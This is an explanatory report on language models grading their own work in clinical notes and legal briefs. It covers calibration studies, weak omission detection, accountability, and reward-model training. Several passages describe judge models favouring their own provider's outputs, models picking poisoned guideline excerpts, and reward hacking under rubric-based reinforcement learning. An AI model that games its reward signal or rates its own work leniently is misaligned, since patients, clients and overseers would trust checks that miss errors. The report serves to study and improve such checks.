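# When language models check their own work in medicine and law: accountability and monitoring

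## What is self-evaluation by a language model, and where is it used in medicine and law?

A large language model is a program that produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next. It learns to do this from statistical patterns in very large collections of writing. In *Artificial Authority*, a review of automated grading in healthcare, Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026) stress that a model can produce fluent answers without explicit understanding or intent.

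In self-evaluation, a language model scores, critiques or approves output that it or another copy of the same model produced. Hospitals use language models to draft notes of patient visits and to answer clinical questions. Law firms use them for research and for first drafts of briefs, the written arguments that lawyers file with a court. Someone has to check this text, and often a language model does the first check, sometimes the same model that wrote the draft.

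The check is automated mostly because of the volume of text. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) mentions one vendor whose system drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. Nobody has enough clinicians to read all of those notes a second time. In a study that Genovese and colleagues review, a model graded a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took around ten minutes. Another team had three clinicians label whether the patient's record supported each of 13,290 statements from hospital summaries. This took 1,618 hours of clinician time, or about seven minutes a statement.

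### How a model grades a text

The software sends the model a prompt containing the draft, instructions and usually a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with points attached. The model returns a verdict, which can be a score, a preference between two drafts or a written critique. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this as ŷ = J(x, C), where ŷ is the verdict, x is the text under evaluation and C is everything else in the prompt (the rubric, reference material, example answers). Researchers call a model used this way a judge model, whether it grades its own output or another system's.

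Some designs get a finer-grained score from the same step. In G-Eval, a method that Genovese and colleagues describe, the model writes out how it will apply each criterion before it gives a rating. The software then averages the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the model put 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5, the score would be 4.4.

A judge that works this way has only x, C and what it learned in training. If the prompt leaves out the current prescribing information, the judge's verdict on a dose depends on what it happened to learn. You et al. survey a newer design, the agentic judge, which looks up missing evidence before it decides. This helps when someone has anticipated which evidence the judge will need.

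### Two drafts that pass

The first case is slightly adapted from Abou Mrad and colleagues. A doctor tells a patient to seek emergency care if the chest pain returns. An AI scribe, software that turns the conversation during a visit into a clinical note, leaves the instruction out. The software then sends the note to a second copy of the model that wrote it, to be checked against a rubric. The rubric has no item for follow-up instructions, and the note passes. The patient heard the advice, but the doctor on call next weekend will not find it in the record, and neither will the patient if they have only the note to refer to.

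In an invented legal example, a lawyer asks a model to draft an argument that a late claim should go ahead. The draft cites an appeal court's decision as holding that courts must excuse any delay that did not harm the other side. The decision exists, but its holding is much narrower. The court excused one delay because the claimant had been in hospital. The lawyer's software then prompts the same model to check whether the case supports the sentence, and the model confirms the citation.

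Neither draft looks wrong, because every sentence in the note is true and the brief cites a real case. A checker has to go through the conversation to find what the note left out, and read the court's opinion to see that the brief misdescribes it.

### Forms of self-evaluation, and checks of other kinds

The simplest form of self-evaluation is stated confidence, in which the model reports how certain it is of its own answer, in words or as a number. This is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration isn't guaranteed, because the model generates its stated confidence the same way it generates the answer. A "high confidence" note beside the misdescribed precedent would add no evidence about what the court held.

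In self-critique, the model writes an assessment of its own draft and usually then revises it. The legal publisher LexisNexis advertises that its British product checks its drafts against the user's instructions for completeness and structure, and revises them where they fall short, before the user sees them.

A product can also send the finished draft back to the same model as a fresh request and ask for a pass or a fail. This second call need not include any memory of the drafting, much like a review by a colleague who hasn't seen the text before. But both calls use the same learned parameters, so if training left the model with a wrong idea of what a case decided, that error is present in both. Genovese and colleagues warn, "A model capable of generating a flawed recommendation may also endorse one."

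Grading by a model from the same family is a borderline case of self-evaluation. A developer might have a small, cheap model write and a larger one from the same family grade. The two are different models, but they tend to share much of their training. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a preference for the outputs of related models among the known biases of LLM judges. For questions of trust, it makes sense to treat such grading as self-evaluation.

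A rule-based check differs from self-evaluation. It can use arithmetic to test whether a daily dose equals the single dose times the number of doses, or a database lookup to test whether a cited case exists. Abou Mrad and colleagues place the boundary at interpretation, because a preset rule can check the arithmetic but only a reading of the source can show whether a note captured what mattered in the visit. LexisNexis (2025) announced in December that an agent built on Shepard's, its citation service, would verify and link the legal citations it recognises. Confirming that a case exists is useful because models do invent cases, but in the late-claim brief this check would correctly confirm that the case is real and miss the error.

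The remaining kind of check uses a judge model from a different family and developer. This removes the most direct overlap between the model that produces the answer and the model that checks it, though models from different families can still make the same mistakes.

### Where hospitals and law firms use these checks

The most detailed public accounts are about clinical notes. Abridge, a company that sells an AI scribe and says tens of thousands of clinicians use it, runs judge models on test notes before a release and on thousands of live notes every day. It validates these judges against clinicians' annotations. It also uses what it calls Editors to correct notes during drafting, before the clinician sees them. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), from the University of Chicago and Abridge, used data from more than 21,000 encounters to turn users' feedback into checklists that a judge model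 can apply.

Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes how such a correction works. A language model that the company trained on over 50,000 examples rates how well the conversation supports each claim in the draft and writes out its reasoning. Another automated system then corrects or deletes each flagged claim, or dismisses the flag. In the company's example, a patient says Prozac, then remembers that the drug is Lexapro, and the system changes the name in the note. The clinician reviews the result before it enters the record.

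According to this description, the detector is a separate, purpose-built model, so this is not self-evaluation in the strict sense. It also starts from the claims in the note, so it would not catch a missing chest-pain instruction.

Less public information is available about diagnostic support. Abridge's *How We Evaluate Clinical Decision Support for Enterprise Readiness* (2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which nearly 40% of clinicians reported using AI for summaries of research and standards of care. The company scores its own tool's answers against more than 1,000 physician-written rubrics, but does not state whether a person or a model does the scoring. Research use is easier to document. Li and colleagues found 134 healthcare studies up to February 2026 that used judge models, many of them in clinical decision support. OpenAI's models were the most frequent judges.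 When an OpenAI model also wrote the answers, the judge and the model it graded came from the same company. Judge models can save a lot of time. In one study that Genovese and colleagues review, a GPT-4o judge cut the work of grading 94 sets of medical questions and answers from about six hours of clinician effort to 35 minutes. Studies like these show how researchers use judge models, but they are weak evidence of what is used in patient care.

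Legal vendors advertise self-checking. When LexisNexis released its assistant Protégé in January 2025, LawSites' *LexisNexis Launches Protégé AI Assistant to General Availability* (2025) reported the company's claim that the tool drafts motions, briefs and complaints and checks its own work before a human reviews it. Tech Brew (2025) quoted the company's description of the tool "reviewing its own work and identifying areas where it can improve its own output". By August, LexisNexis (2025) had a dedicated Reflection Agent that "reviews and strengthens the final response".

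Its main competitor sells something closer to what the late-claim brief needed. In August, Thomson Reuters (2026) launched a new version of its assistant CoCounsel Legal, with one tool that drafts briefs and another, Deep Research Verify, that checks whether the cited authority supports a given legal assertion. The company says CoCounsel has one million professional users in 107 countries and territories, but that figure covers the whole product line and the customers include large accounting firms, so it is a poor guide to how many lawyers use the verification tool. By the company's count, customers also include 47 American state courts and the federal court system. In September, Thomson Reuters (2026) described a setting for judges and their clerks that compares the issues across the parties' briefs and drafts statements of fact.

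It is hard to tell from the outside whether any of this is self-evaluation. The legal version of Protégé uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. LawSites' *Three Years After Launching as First AI Legal Assistant* (2026) reports that CoCounsel uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as well as Thomson Reuters' own. Neither company said in its launch announcement which model reviews the draft or whether the same model wrote it, so a law firm has to ask how independent the check is.

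### What happens to the score

A judge model's pass mark has no effect until a person or system acts on it. Abou Mrad and colleagues sort judge models into three roles, which can overlap, based on what people and systems do with the result.

A score can be used to observe or inform, such as by benchmarking a system or appearing beside a note that a clinician is reviewing anyway, without changing which notes are reviewed or in what order. It can also be used to shape or select, such as by blocking, ranking or revising a draft, or by determining which cases a clinician sees first or which version of the software goes live. Abridge's Editors shape notes this way. Finally, a score can supply the labels or rewards used to train the model itself.

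Teams can move from observing to selecting without noticing. If engineers compare two versions by the judge's scores and keep the higher-scoring one, they are using the judge to select, whatever they call it. The choice of judge then matters. In one experiment that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, replacing an expert panel with a single judge model for rating clinical texts changed the preferred text in 41.7% of the pairwise comparisons.

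These roles matter for responsibility because they change who made the decision. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose asking who or what supplied the evidence for a change. If a clinician read the underlying case and chose what to fix, the clinician directed the repair. If the judge's verdict was enough, the judge drove the change, even if a person carried it out. They make an exception for routing, because a score that decides which cases get reviewed has shaped the outcome, however carefully clinicians handle the cases that reach them.

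In the chest-pain example, the pass might appear as a green tick beside a note that the doctor must read and sign. She was in the room, knows what she told the patient, and is responsible for catching the omission. If a pass instead lets the note skip review, no clinician decides anything about that note. The decision that mattered came months earlier, when someone chose the rubric and agreed that a pass would be good enough. That person may work for the developer, which built the product, or for the deployer, the hospital that uses it. If the pass also feeds into training, it makes the model slightly more likely to leave out the instruction, and the effect appears later in other patients' records without any single decision having caused it.

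The same holds for the brief. A lawyer who sees "citation confirmed" while she has the opinion open on her desk can still check the citation herself. If her firm sends only the failed citations to a human, nobody reviews the ones marked as confirmed.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

These words are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech, but it is useful to distinguish them when a machine has approved an error, because they can apply to different people.

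Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, and to accept the consequences or put things right if it was wrong. It tends to come with a role. The doctor owes an explanation because she signed the note, and the hospital owes one because it chose the scribe, even if both acted sensibly.

Moral blame depends on what a person knew, what she could have done and how much care she took. A doctor who has two minutes for each note and sees a green tick beside every one deserves some blame for the missing follow-up instruction, but perhaps not much. A product manager who knew that the rubric ignored follow-up instructions and shipped it anyway deserves more, though the patient may never learn who that manager was.

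Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. If the chest pain never returns, there is probably nothing to compensate, but the hospital still owes the patient a corrected record. If opposing counsel spots the misdescribed precedent before the hearing and the client loses nothing, he has little to sue for, but the court can still demand an explanation from the lawyer and penalise her. The law also sometimes makes a company pay for harm from a defective product without finding that anyone there was at fault.

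The model has none of these duties. It can generate text labelled as an explanation, but it cannot lose a licence, pay damages or be affected by a reprimand. When it approves its own draft and the draft contains an error, the developer, the deployer or the professional who signed it is accountable.

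## How well do models catch their own errors?

In clinical tests, models have mostly been poor at telling which of their own answers are wrong, and models that judge text have been worst at noticing omissions. The first finding comes from tests in which models rate their confidence in their own answers, which is self-evaluation in the strict sense. The second comes mostly from tests in which a model judges text that a person or another model wrote, so it is only weak evidence of how well a model would check its own draft. Almost all of this research is clinical, and there is no good reason to expect the same percentages in legal work.

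### Stated confidence

Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, can be written as P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every level of confidence p.

Calibration alone isn't enough to identify errors, though. A model that is right 74% of the time and reports 74% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to look up, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. To help, the confidence also has to be lower when the model is wrong, a property researchers call discrimination.

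*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence for 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several small open models. Each model answered 1,965 multiple-choice questions (655 from medical licensing exams, each in three wordings) and divided 100 points of confidence among the four options. Average confidence was 76.1% when the models were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Llama-3-70B had the widest gap, about six points, and Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

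Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, averaging 67.4% confidence on wrong answers and 70.5% on right ones. A doctor would therefore learn very little about an answer from a "70%" beside it, even though the model looks almost calibrated overall, with 69.7% average confidence and 74% accuracy. Less accurate models also tended to be more confident (r = −0.40). Gemini, for instance, averaged 86.5% confidence and 59.1% accuracy.

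Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, tested models on a task closer to clinical use than exam questions. They generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 real radiology reports. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 12,000 answers, each with a confidence score from 1 to 10. The highest correlation between confidence and answer quality for any of the three models was r = 0.124, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

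The models barely used the confidence scale, with Grok giving 69.2% of its answers a 10 and GPT-4o mini giving 84.0% of its answers a 9. Correlations tend to be low when nearly every answer is good and nearly every score is a 9 or 10, so r = 0.124 may understate the models' ability a little. However, a clinic that released only the answers GPT-4o mini scored at 8 or above would have gained nothing, because about 16.1% of them fell short, the same share as among all its answers. Across the three models, 129 of the 146 answers with clinically significant errors had a confidence score of 8 or more (the paper's abstract gives the total as 131).

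A Gemini 2.5 Flash judge scored the quality of these answers, and radiologists checked a sample of 1,200. The radiologists first worked blind, but the panel that settled disagreements read the judge's reasons, so the reference standard is not fully independent of the judge.

*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, a preprint by Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), tested whether 21 models could tell a genuine guideline excerpt from one the researchers had altered. For each of 500 patient cases, each model saw both versions and had to pick the trustworthy one. The models picked the altered version in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions. Their confidence was 0.90 or higher in 35.5% of these failures according to the results section, but in 44.3% according to the discussion section. Only GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek Reasoner were significantly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

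The order of the two excerpts affected accuracy far more than it should have. Accuracy was 82.3% when the genuine excerpt came first and 36.7% when the altered one did. The model's explanations gave little warning of errors, since it described the excerpts as equivalent in two-thirds of its wrong choices. The test forces a choice between two documents, whereas a real system could retrieve a third or decline to choose.

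### Reading the probabilities directly

Some developers let customers see the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word), so software can also get a confidence figure without asking the model for one. On a multiple-choice question, that figure is the probability of the letter the model chose.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared stated confidence with token probability for nine models on 2,522 US medical licensing questions. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5. The AUROC ranged from 0.51 (Phi-3-Mini) to 0.70 (GPT-4o) for stated confidence, and from 0.70 (GPT-3.5) to 0.87 (GPT-4o) for token probability.

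For GPT-4o this is good enough to be useful. The model answered 89% of the questions correctly, and 79% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones scored above the best cut-off. A reviewer who checked only the answers below the cut-off would read about 28 of every 100, including nine or ten of the 11 wrong ones.

Checking token probabilities works best when the whole answer is a single token. A clinical note has hundreds of tokens, many of which could be different without changing the meaning. If an AI scribe leaves out an instruction, there is no token for it and so no probability to check. The method also requires access to the probabilities. The study excluded the Claude and Gemini models because their developers did not provide them at the time of the research in 2024.

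All four studies used models as their developers shipped them, so they don't show how much it would help to train a model to report its own doubts or faults. Better models may make errors easier to catch. In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, both measures identified wrong answers more reliably as model accuracy increased.

### When a model grades its own work

The worry about self-preference dates from the first studies of judge models. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers 85% of the time. The 2023 study also found biases towards the judge's own output, longer answers and answers in a particular position.

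*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) provides the closest recent clinical evidence. It tested whether models commit to an answer when a case lacks the information to support one. GPT-5.5 ranked second-safest when it did the grading itself, but near the bottom when judges from other companies did it.

Some of that gap could arise because one judge is lenient with every model. When the researchers adjusted for general leniency, the advantage from sharing a provider with the judge shrank but remained across the panel of models. For GPT-5.5 alone, it was not statistically significant. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that judges favour their own provider's models, but little evidence of how large the effect is for any one model. The researchers advise against ranking a model with a judge from the same provider.

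The wording of the instruction has a much larger effect. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for possible errors. In a separate step, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each checked these against the note and the transcript. Claude Opus 5 was therefore checking its own output in half of this review, although that output was a list of possible errors, not a note.

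The team then took 1,295 of the proposals and varied only the instruction. Claude Opus 5 confirmed 9.3% of its own proposals when told to refute a proposal if there was any defensible way to do so, and 79.0% when told to apply the standard of an informal reviewer about to sign off the note. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error was 27.8% under the strict instruction and 96.5% under the lenient one.

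Claude Opus 5 showed no obvious favouritism towards its own proposals. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 confirmed 17.8% of them, nearly twice as many as Claude Opus 5 did. Claude Opus 5 may have been hard on its own work, or it may be a hard reviewer in general, and the study design can't distinguish between these explanations.

The errors that survived the strict review were almost all real, but the review also discarded real errors that matter. Of the surviving errors, a physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 in a blind review, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The same physician also looked at nine proposals that the strict review had rejected and judged all nine to be genuine errors. The independent clinician said the same of four others. The researchers had picked these from the rejected proposals that the models rated as important, so they aren't typical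 of everything the review rejected.

The rubric can also affect the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a statistical probe that predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance from the text of the rubric alone, without access to the answer being evaluated. The researchers don't claim to have shown cause, but a judge that responded only to the quality of the answer should be harder to predict this way. If a developer reports that its checker finds errors in 2% of notes, that figure is of little use to a hospital unless the developer also discloses the model, the instruction and the rubric.

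None of these studies measured the full process that legal vendors advertise, in which a model criticises its draft and then rewrites it. Rewriting might improve a draft in other ways, but if the critique misses an error, nothing prompts the model to fix it.

### Errors of omission

The scribe's note in the chest-pain example passed because the rubric had no item for follow-up instructions. A natural fix is to add a line to the judge's prompt asking whether anything important is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in a preprint, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. The lead author works at a company that runs its own judge model.

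The researchers built 500 pairs of notes in which the notes differ by a single error. In 298 pairs, the flawed note lacks a fact that the conversation established, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered fact. The judge scores each note against the transcript. The researchers then count how often the flawed note gets the lower score, counting a tie as half, so a judge that can't tell the difference gets 0.5.

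Eight versions of the judge, all using the same GPT-family model, scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The best version used the extra line about missing information, a 0-to-10 scale, and an average over eight runs.

These figures overstate how well the judge would do in a hospital, which never has a perfect version of a note for comparison. When the judge saw one note at a time, its best version flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of perfect notes. Two versions that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness were not much better at telling the two kinds of note apart. They flagged over 40% of notes with an omission, but also about 32% of perfect notes.

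Detection stayed low in a small experiment that varied the prompt for the team's own production judge. The original prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". When the team deleted that line, detection went from 16.4% to 13.1%. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of perfect notes.

False statements are probably easier for the judge to catch than omissions because it can compare a false statement with the transcript, while an omission leaves no text to compare. Fox and colleagues base this explanation partly on earlier work outside medicine by Fu and colleagues (2025), who showed models an original document and an edited copy side by side. The models were good at finding insertions but much worse at finding deletions.

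People don't seem to have this weakness. In a separate study of AI-drafted messages to patients, which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, but they did about equally well on omissions and factual mistakes. A doctor and a judge model will therefore tend to miss different errors, which is an argument for using both.

DeLucia and colleagues got a similar result when they tested how well GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3-70B and OpenBioLLM-70B could identify answers to patients' questions that clinicians considered incomplete. The AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, and the model with extra biomedical training did no better than the general ones. Using the models to screen answers would have saved clinicians almost no work, because they would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

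Even when a judge model agreed with a clinician that an answer was incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. In one example about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician said the answer lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model's critique said it lacked a list of conditions such as preeclampsia. A developer who revised the answer to address the model's critique would not have addressed the clinician's concern. One weakness of the study is that GPT-4.1 produced the reference labels for the larger of its two datasets, by applying criteria that clinicians had written.

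The altered-guidelines experiment also fits the pattern. Models chose the altered excerpt 61.7% of the time when the alteration removed a drug warning, and 11.9% of the time when it added a notice that the document was out of date.

### Does a judge from another family help?

Suppose two judges each miss 60% of omissions. If their misses are independent, 36% of omissions get past both. If they miss the same omissions, the second judge catches nothing new, and 60% still get through.

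Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* that when judges come from the same model family, high agreement between them could reflect shared gaps in knowledge. This is plausible, but the review does not measure the effect.

The GPT-5.5 result suggests that using a judge from another company deals with favouritism, but other problems remain. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the judges were more generous than clinicians overall, and even when all the judges agreed, the stricter clinician disagreed with them on about one item in four.

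Judge models in general seem to be weak at detecting omissions. When Fox and colleagues reran two of their eight prompts on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored about 0.95 on added or altered facts but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. Gemini did better than the GPT judge in one respect. With one of the prompts, it flagged around 20% of notes with an omission and under 4% of perfect ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because the GPT judge ran with reasoning switched off, which the Gemini service did not allow.

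In the scribe audit, adding GPT-5.5 and a third model as a tiebreaker raised the share of confirmed errors from 9.3% to 10.3%. The larger panel confirmed 38 errors that Claude Opus 5 alone had rejected and dropped 25 that Claude Opus 5 had confirmed. Adding a second model family therefore changed which errors were confirmed, but it affected the count far less than the wording of the instruction did.

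A different judge may also flag too many answers. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 used the same rubric to label answers as safe or unsafe. To find out which model's threshold was right, the researchers prepared a set of 90 answers for clinicians to review, weighted towards those that GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe and Claude Sonnet 5 had called safe. Clinicians considered so few answers unsafe, in this set and another of 120, that the researchers couldn't estimate what share of unsafe answers the judge catches. That hints that some of GPT-5.4-nano's flags were false alarms, but it doesn't show how many.

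### Where checks work better

The most promising way to catch omissions is to have the software list the facts established in the conversation and then search the note for each one, rather than ask whether anything is missing. For the chest-pain visit, the list would include "seek emergency care if the pain returns" before the software processed the note, so it would be searching for a specific sentence.

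Fox and colleagues tested two ways of checking medical notes for missing facts. The first, a pipeline of separate steps, grades each fact by clinical importance and flags a note if a critical fact is absent. It caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of perfect notes. Each flag names the missing fact, so a doctor can settle it in seconds. The second method puts the whole procedure into one prompt and lets the model reason. It caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of perfect notes, and it cost about five cents a note. Its flags, however, are only scores below 10, with no explanation.

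This is a large improvement on 8.3%, but most omissions still go undetected. Even among those graded critical, the single prompt missed about two in five. When the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, the single prompt caught 7% of omissions and the pipeline's rule caught none. An example is a finding that is mentioned in the diagnosis but left out of the examination section. The thresholds also didn't transfer to real notes from commercial scribes, so a hospital would have to set its own.

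The researchers acknowledge that listing facts may have worked well on their test because they built the test the same way. They partly answer this objection by showing that a cruder fact-listing method with entirely different prompts ranked the notes about as well. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time, but this physician was one of the paper's authors.

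Judges have done well on some narrower tasks. Genovese and colleagues describe a GPT-4o judge of medical answers whose average error, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from 1.20 to 0.62 as its developers added worked examples and scoring guidelines. It also flagged mistakes that human reviewers had missed, such as non-asthma drugs in an answer about asthma medication. Judges are good at catching errors of addition like this one. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge of answers to patients' questions about surgery closely matched physicians' classifications, although the researchers do not claim that the two are equivalent.

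Rubrics written for the individual case may help too. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians and a language model each wrote rubrics for the same patient encounters, and the researchers compared how the rubrics ranked a set of AI-written notes. The model's rankings agreed with clinicians' less than clinicians' did with one another in the first four experiments, but at least as well in the last three. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) used generated rubrics for the harder task of scoring a good medical answer above a nearly identical one with a fault. The rubrics helped, but the judge still scored the good answer higher less than 40% of the time, with many ties.

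Judge models agree with clinicians less on some tasks partly because the clinicians disagree with each other, which leaves no single view for a model to match. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found agreement between judge models and physicians of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. On the reasoning tasks, physicians agreed with each other about as little as they agreed with the judges.

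The newest model named in any of these studies is Claude Opus 5, which Fox and colleagues ran in August 2026. Most of the confidence results come from models at least one generation older, and the percentages don't cover models released in autumn 2026. Newer models may well do better on stated confidence. It is less clear that greater capability alone will be enough to catch omissions, because when Fox and colleagues gave their judges more room to reason, the judges got better at detecting both omissions and added or altered facts, but the gap between the two kinds of error grew.

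### What a check does to 1,000 notes

Studies often summarise a judge by how often it agrees with clinicians, but this number can be badly misleading when errors are rare. In an invented set of 1,000 notes, clinicians rate 20 as unsafe. A judge that flags 10% of the unsafe notes (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the safe ones (its specificity) would agree with the clinicians on about 93% of the notes while missing 18 of the 20 unsafe ones.

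The model flags two of the 20 notes that clinicians judged unsafe and 49 of the 980 they judged safe. It agrees with the clinicians on 93.3% of the notes, counting the two unsafe notes it caught and the 931 safe notes it passed. But 18 of the 949 notes it passed are unsafe, so the check lowers the error rate only from 2.0% of all notes to 1.9% of those that passed.

A program that passed every note without reading it would score higher on this measure, at 98% agreement. The table below adds two more checks. The fact-listing row is only an illustration, because it uses the single-prompt rates from Fox and colleagues, who measured them on omissions and not on unsafe notes in general. The over-flagging row is invented, like the first example.

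| Check | Sensitivity | Specificity | Notes flagged | Unsafe notes among those passed | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 98.0% |
| Invented example | 10% | 95% | 51 | 18 of 949 (1.9%) | 93.3% |
| Fact-listing prompt | 36.9% | 93.8% | 68 | about 13 of 932 (1.4%) | 92.7% |
| Invented over-flagging check | 100% | 60% | 412 | 0 of 588 | 60.8% |

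Agreement falls at every step as the check catches more unsafe notes, so a hospital that chose its checker by agreement would pick the one that does nothing. Cohen's kappa is less misleading because it corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. For the invented example it is about 0.03, where 0 means no better than chance. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful still, because the hospital can use them to work out how many notes its doctors will have to read and how many unsafe ones the check will miss. However, measuring sensitivity requires enough unsafe notes. In the radiology study, only two of 1,200 answers received full marks from the judge but were considered seriously wrong by the specialists. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because at the rate in the full set, only about 15 of the 1,200 answers would have been seriously wrong.

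Many researchers do little to check the language models they use as judges. Of the 49 healthcare studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 36 involved human experts in some way, with a median of three experts, and 13 involved none. Twenty-seven relied on GPT-family judges alone. Only two tested whether a judge favoured its own output, and none tested whether a judge's verdicts stay the same over time. In a review of 134 studies, Li and colleagues found that when researchers compared judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a great deal by task.

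## How do reward signals obscure who is responsible?

When a developer trains a model on a judge's scores, errors that the judge misses can become more common, and it gets harder to tell who is responsible for each one. A score doesn't include the reasons behind it, training can combine millions of scores, and outsiders seldom see what the developer rewarded. But people choose what to reward, and in the published medical cases those choices explain much of what went wrong.

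### From comparisons to behaviour

A developer who wants better answers usually can't write a formula for "better", so the common method starts from comparisons. A labeller reads two answers to the same question and picks one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, which gives any answer a single number, r. The fit assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

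If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

The developer then trains the language model on these scores. In the method that most of the medical studies below use, the model writes several answers to each prompt. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely. Over thousands of prompts this raises the expected reward. It can also push the model towards strange text that happens to score well, so many developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing,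 Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual objective this way, which in symbols is

E[r] − β × KL(trained model, starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models spread probability over possible answers. The developer sets β. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and β = 0 removes the limit.

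Suppose labellers compare two versions of the chest-pain note without hearing the visit. One leaves out the emergency instruction and reads more smoothly, so they prefer it. The reward model then scores similar notes a little higher, and the scribe writes more of them.

### When a model replaces the labellers

A language model can make the comparisons instead. The developer gives it principles, asks which of two answers follows them better, and trains the reward model on its choices. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, applied one fixed set of principles to every task. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces today's rubric rewards back to it.

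In self-rewarding, the strictest form of self-evaluation, the model in training grades its own answers and then trains on the grades. If the model wrongly believes that courts must excuse any harmless delay, it will give good marks to a brief that says so, and training will reinforce the belief. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that gains measured by a model's own rubric grading may not hold up under stronger graders.

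People still choose the principles and the grading model, but a clinician or lawyer no longer reads the particular text and has the chance to object to it.

### Writing the criteria down

Rubric rewards replace the hidden standard with a written one. In medicine, the template is HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. Each criterion in a rubric carries positive or negative points. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the net points earned divided by the total positive points available. If a rubric offers 20 positive points, an answer that earns 14 of them but loses 4 under a negative criterion scores 10 out of 20, or 50%.

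Developers have since turned this kind of test into a reward. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes training on the subset of HealthBench criteria on which physicians strongly agreed, such as emergency referral. The reward was a weighted total of yes-or-no verdicts. *ResidencyRL* (2026) trains a model on simulated consultations. A judge model rates 26 aspects of each consultation and checks up to eight safety flags. The software combines these results with penalties for things like formatting errors into one number between −3 and 3.

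Outsiders can dispute the choices made in a written reward. *RSIMed* (2026) publishes the reward weights for a medical model, which assign 20% to an exact match with the reference answer and another 20% to putting the final answer in a box. A physician who thinks the box should count for less than the diagnosis can object to those weights. She could not raise that objection to a reward model fitted to comparisons, because it has no readable list of weights for each criterion.

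### A rubric that favours the wrong reply

A hypothetical rubric scores replies to a patient who writes that he has chest pain. It gives 8 points for telling him to call emergency services at once, and 3 points for each of four other pieces of advice: rest, write down when the pain began, keep a list of medicines, and ask about a cholesterol test.

A reply with only the advice scores 12, and a reply with only the decisive instruction scores 8. If the model produces both replies in training, training compares each score with their average, 10, so the advice becomes more likely and the instruction less likely.

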